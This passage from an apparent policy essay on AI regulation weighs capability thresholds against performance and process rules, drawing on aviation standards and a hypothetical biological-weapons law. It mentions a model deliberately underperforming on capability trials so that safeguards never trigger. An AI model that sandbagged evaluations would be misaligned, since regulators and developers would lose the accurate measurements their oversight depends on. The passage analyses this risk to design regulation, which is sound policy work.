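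### Whether the three are rivals

Performance rules, process rules and capability thresholds are mostly complementary. A threshold determines when duties begin, and the other two determine what the duties are. Aviation has combined them for decades. Once engineers class a possible failure as catastrophic (the threshold), equipment must meet the limit of one in a billion (a performance rule) and software must meet the 71 objectives of Level A (a process rule).

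Coglianese and Crum likewise use thresholds to decide when to require a risk-management process, which they call a leash. They suggest asking what the worst result of using the AI could be. For a tool that recommends films, it might be that customers cancel their subscriptions, which would not justify regulation. They would also allow narrow fixed rules alongside the process. For example, a law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks for instructions on self-harm. An AI-assisted braking system could face the same test as any other brakes.

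The distinction between capability thresholds and performance rules breaks down when crossing a threshold triggers a ban. If a law forbids the release of any model that at least doubles novices' success at making a weapon, then every released model must stay below that level, which is a performance rule. Enforcing it requires a test that works even when a developer or a model has a reason to underperform. Thresholds that only trigger safeguards depend on the same test, because the safeguards never start if a model hides its ability.

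This affects the order in which duties should begin. Suppose a law on biological weapons sets a low threshold for spending or computation and requires every developer above it to report incidents, protect its weights, monitor its models and run a trial with 400 novices. If the trial shows that a model raises the novices' success rate by half, the developer must also add safeguards strong enough to defeat a stated kind of attacker. A model that deliberately underperformed in the trial would still be subject to monitoring and reporting. If the law instead postponed every duty until a trial gave an alarming result, it would not require anyone to monitor that model.

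The process duties also have to cover dangers that no trial was designed to find. Performance rules and capability thresholds cannot do this, because people can only measure a danger they have already identified. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.
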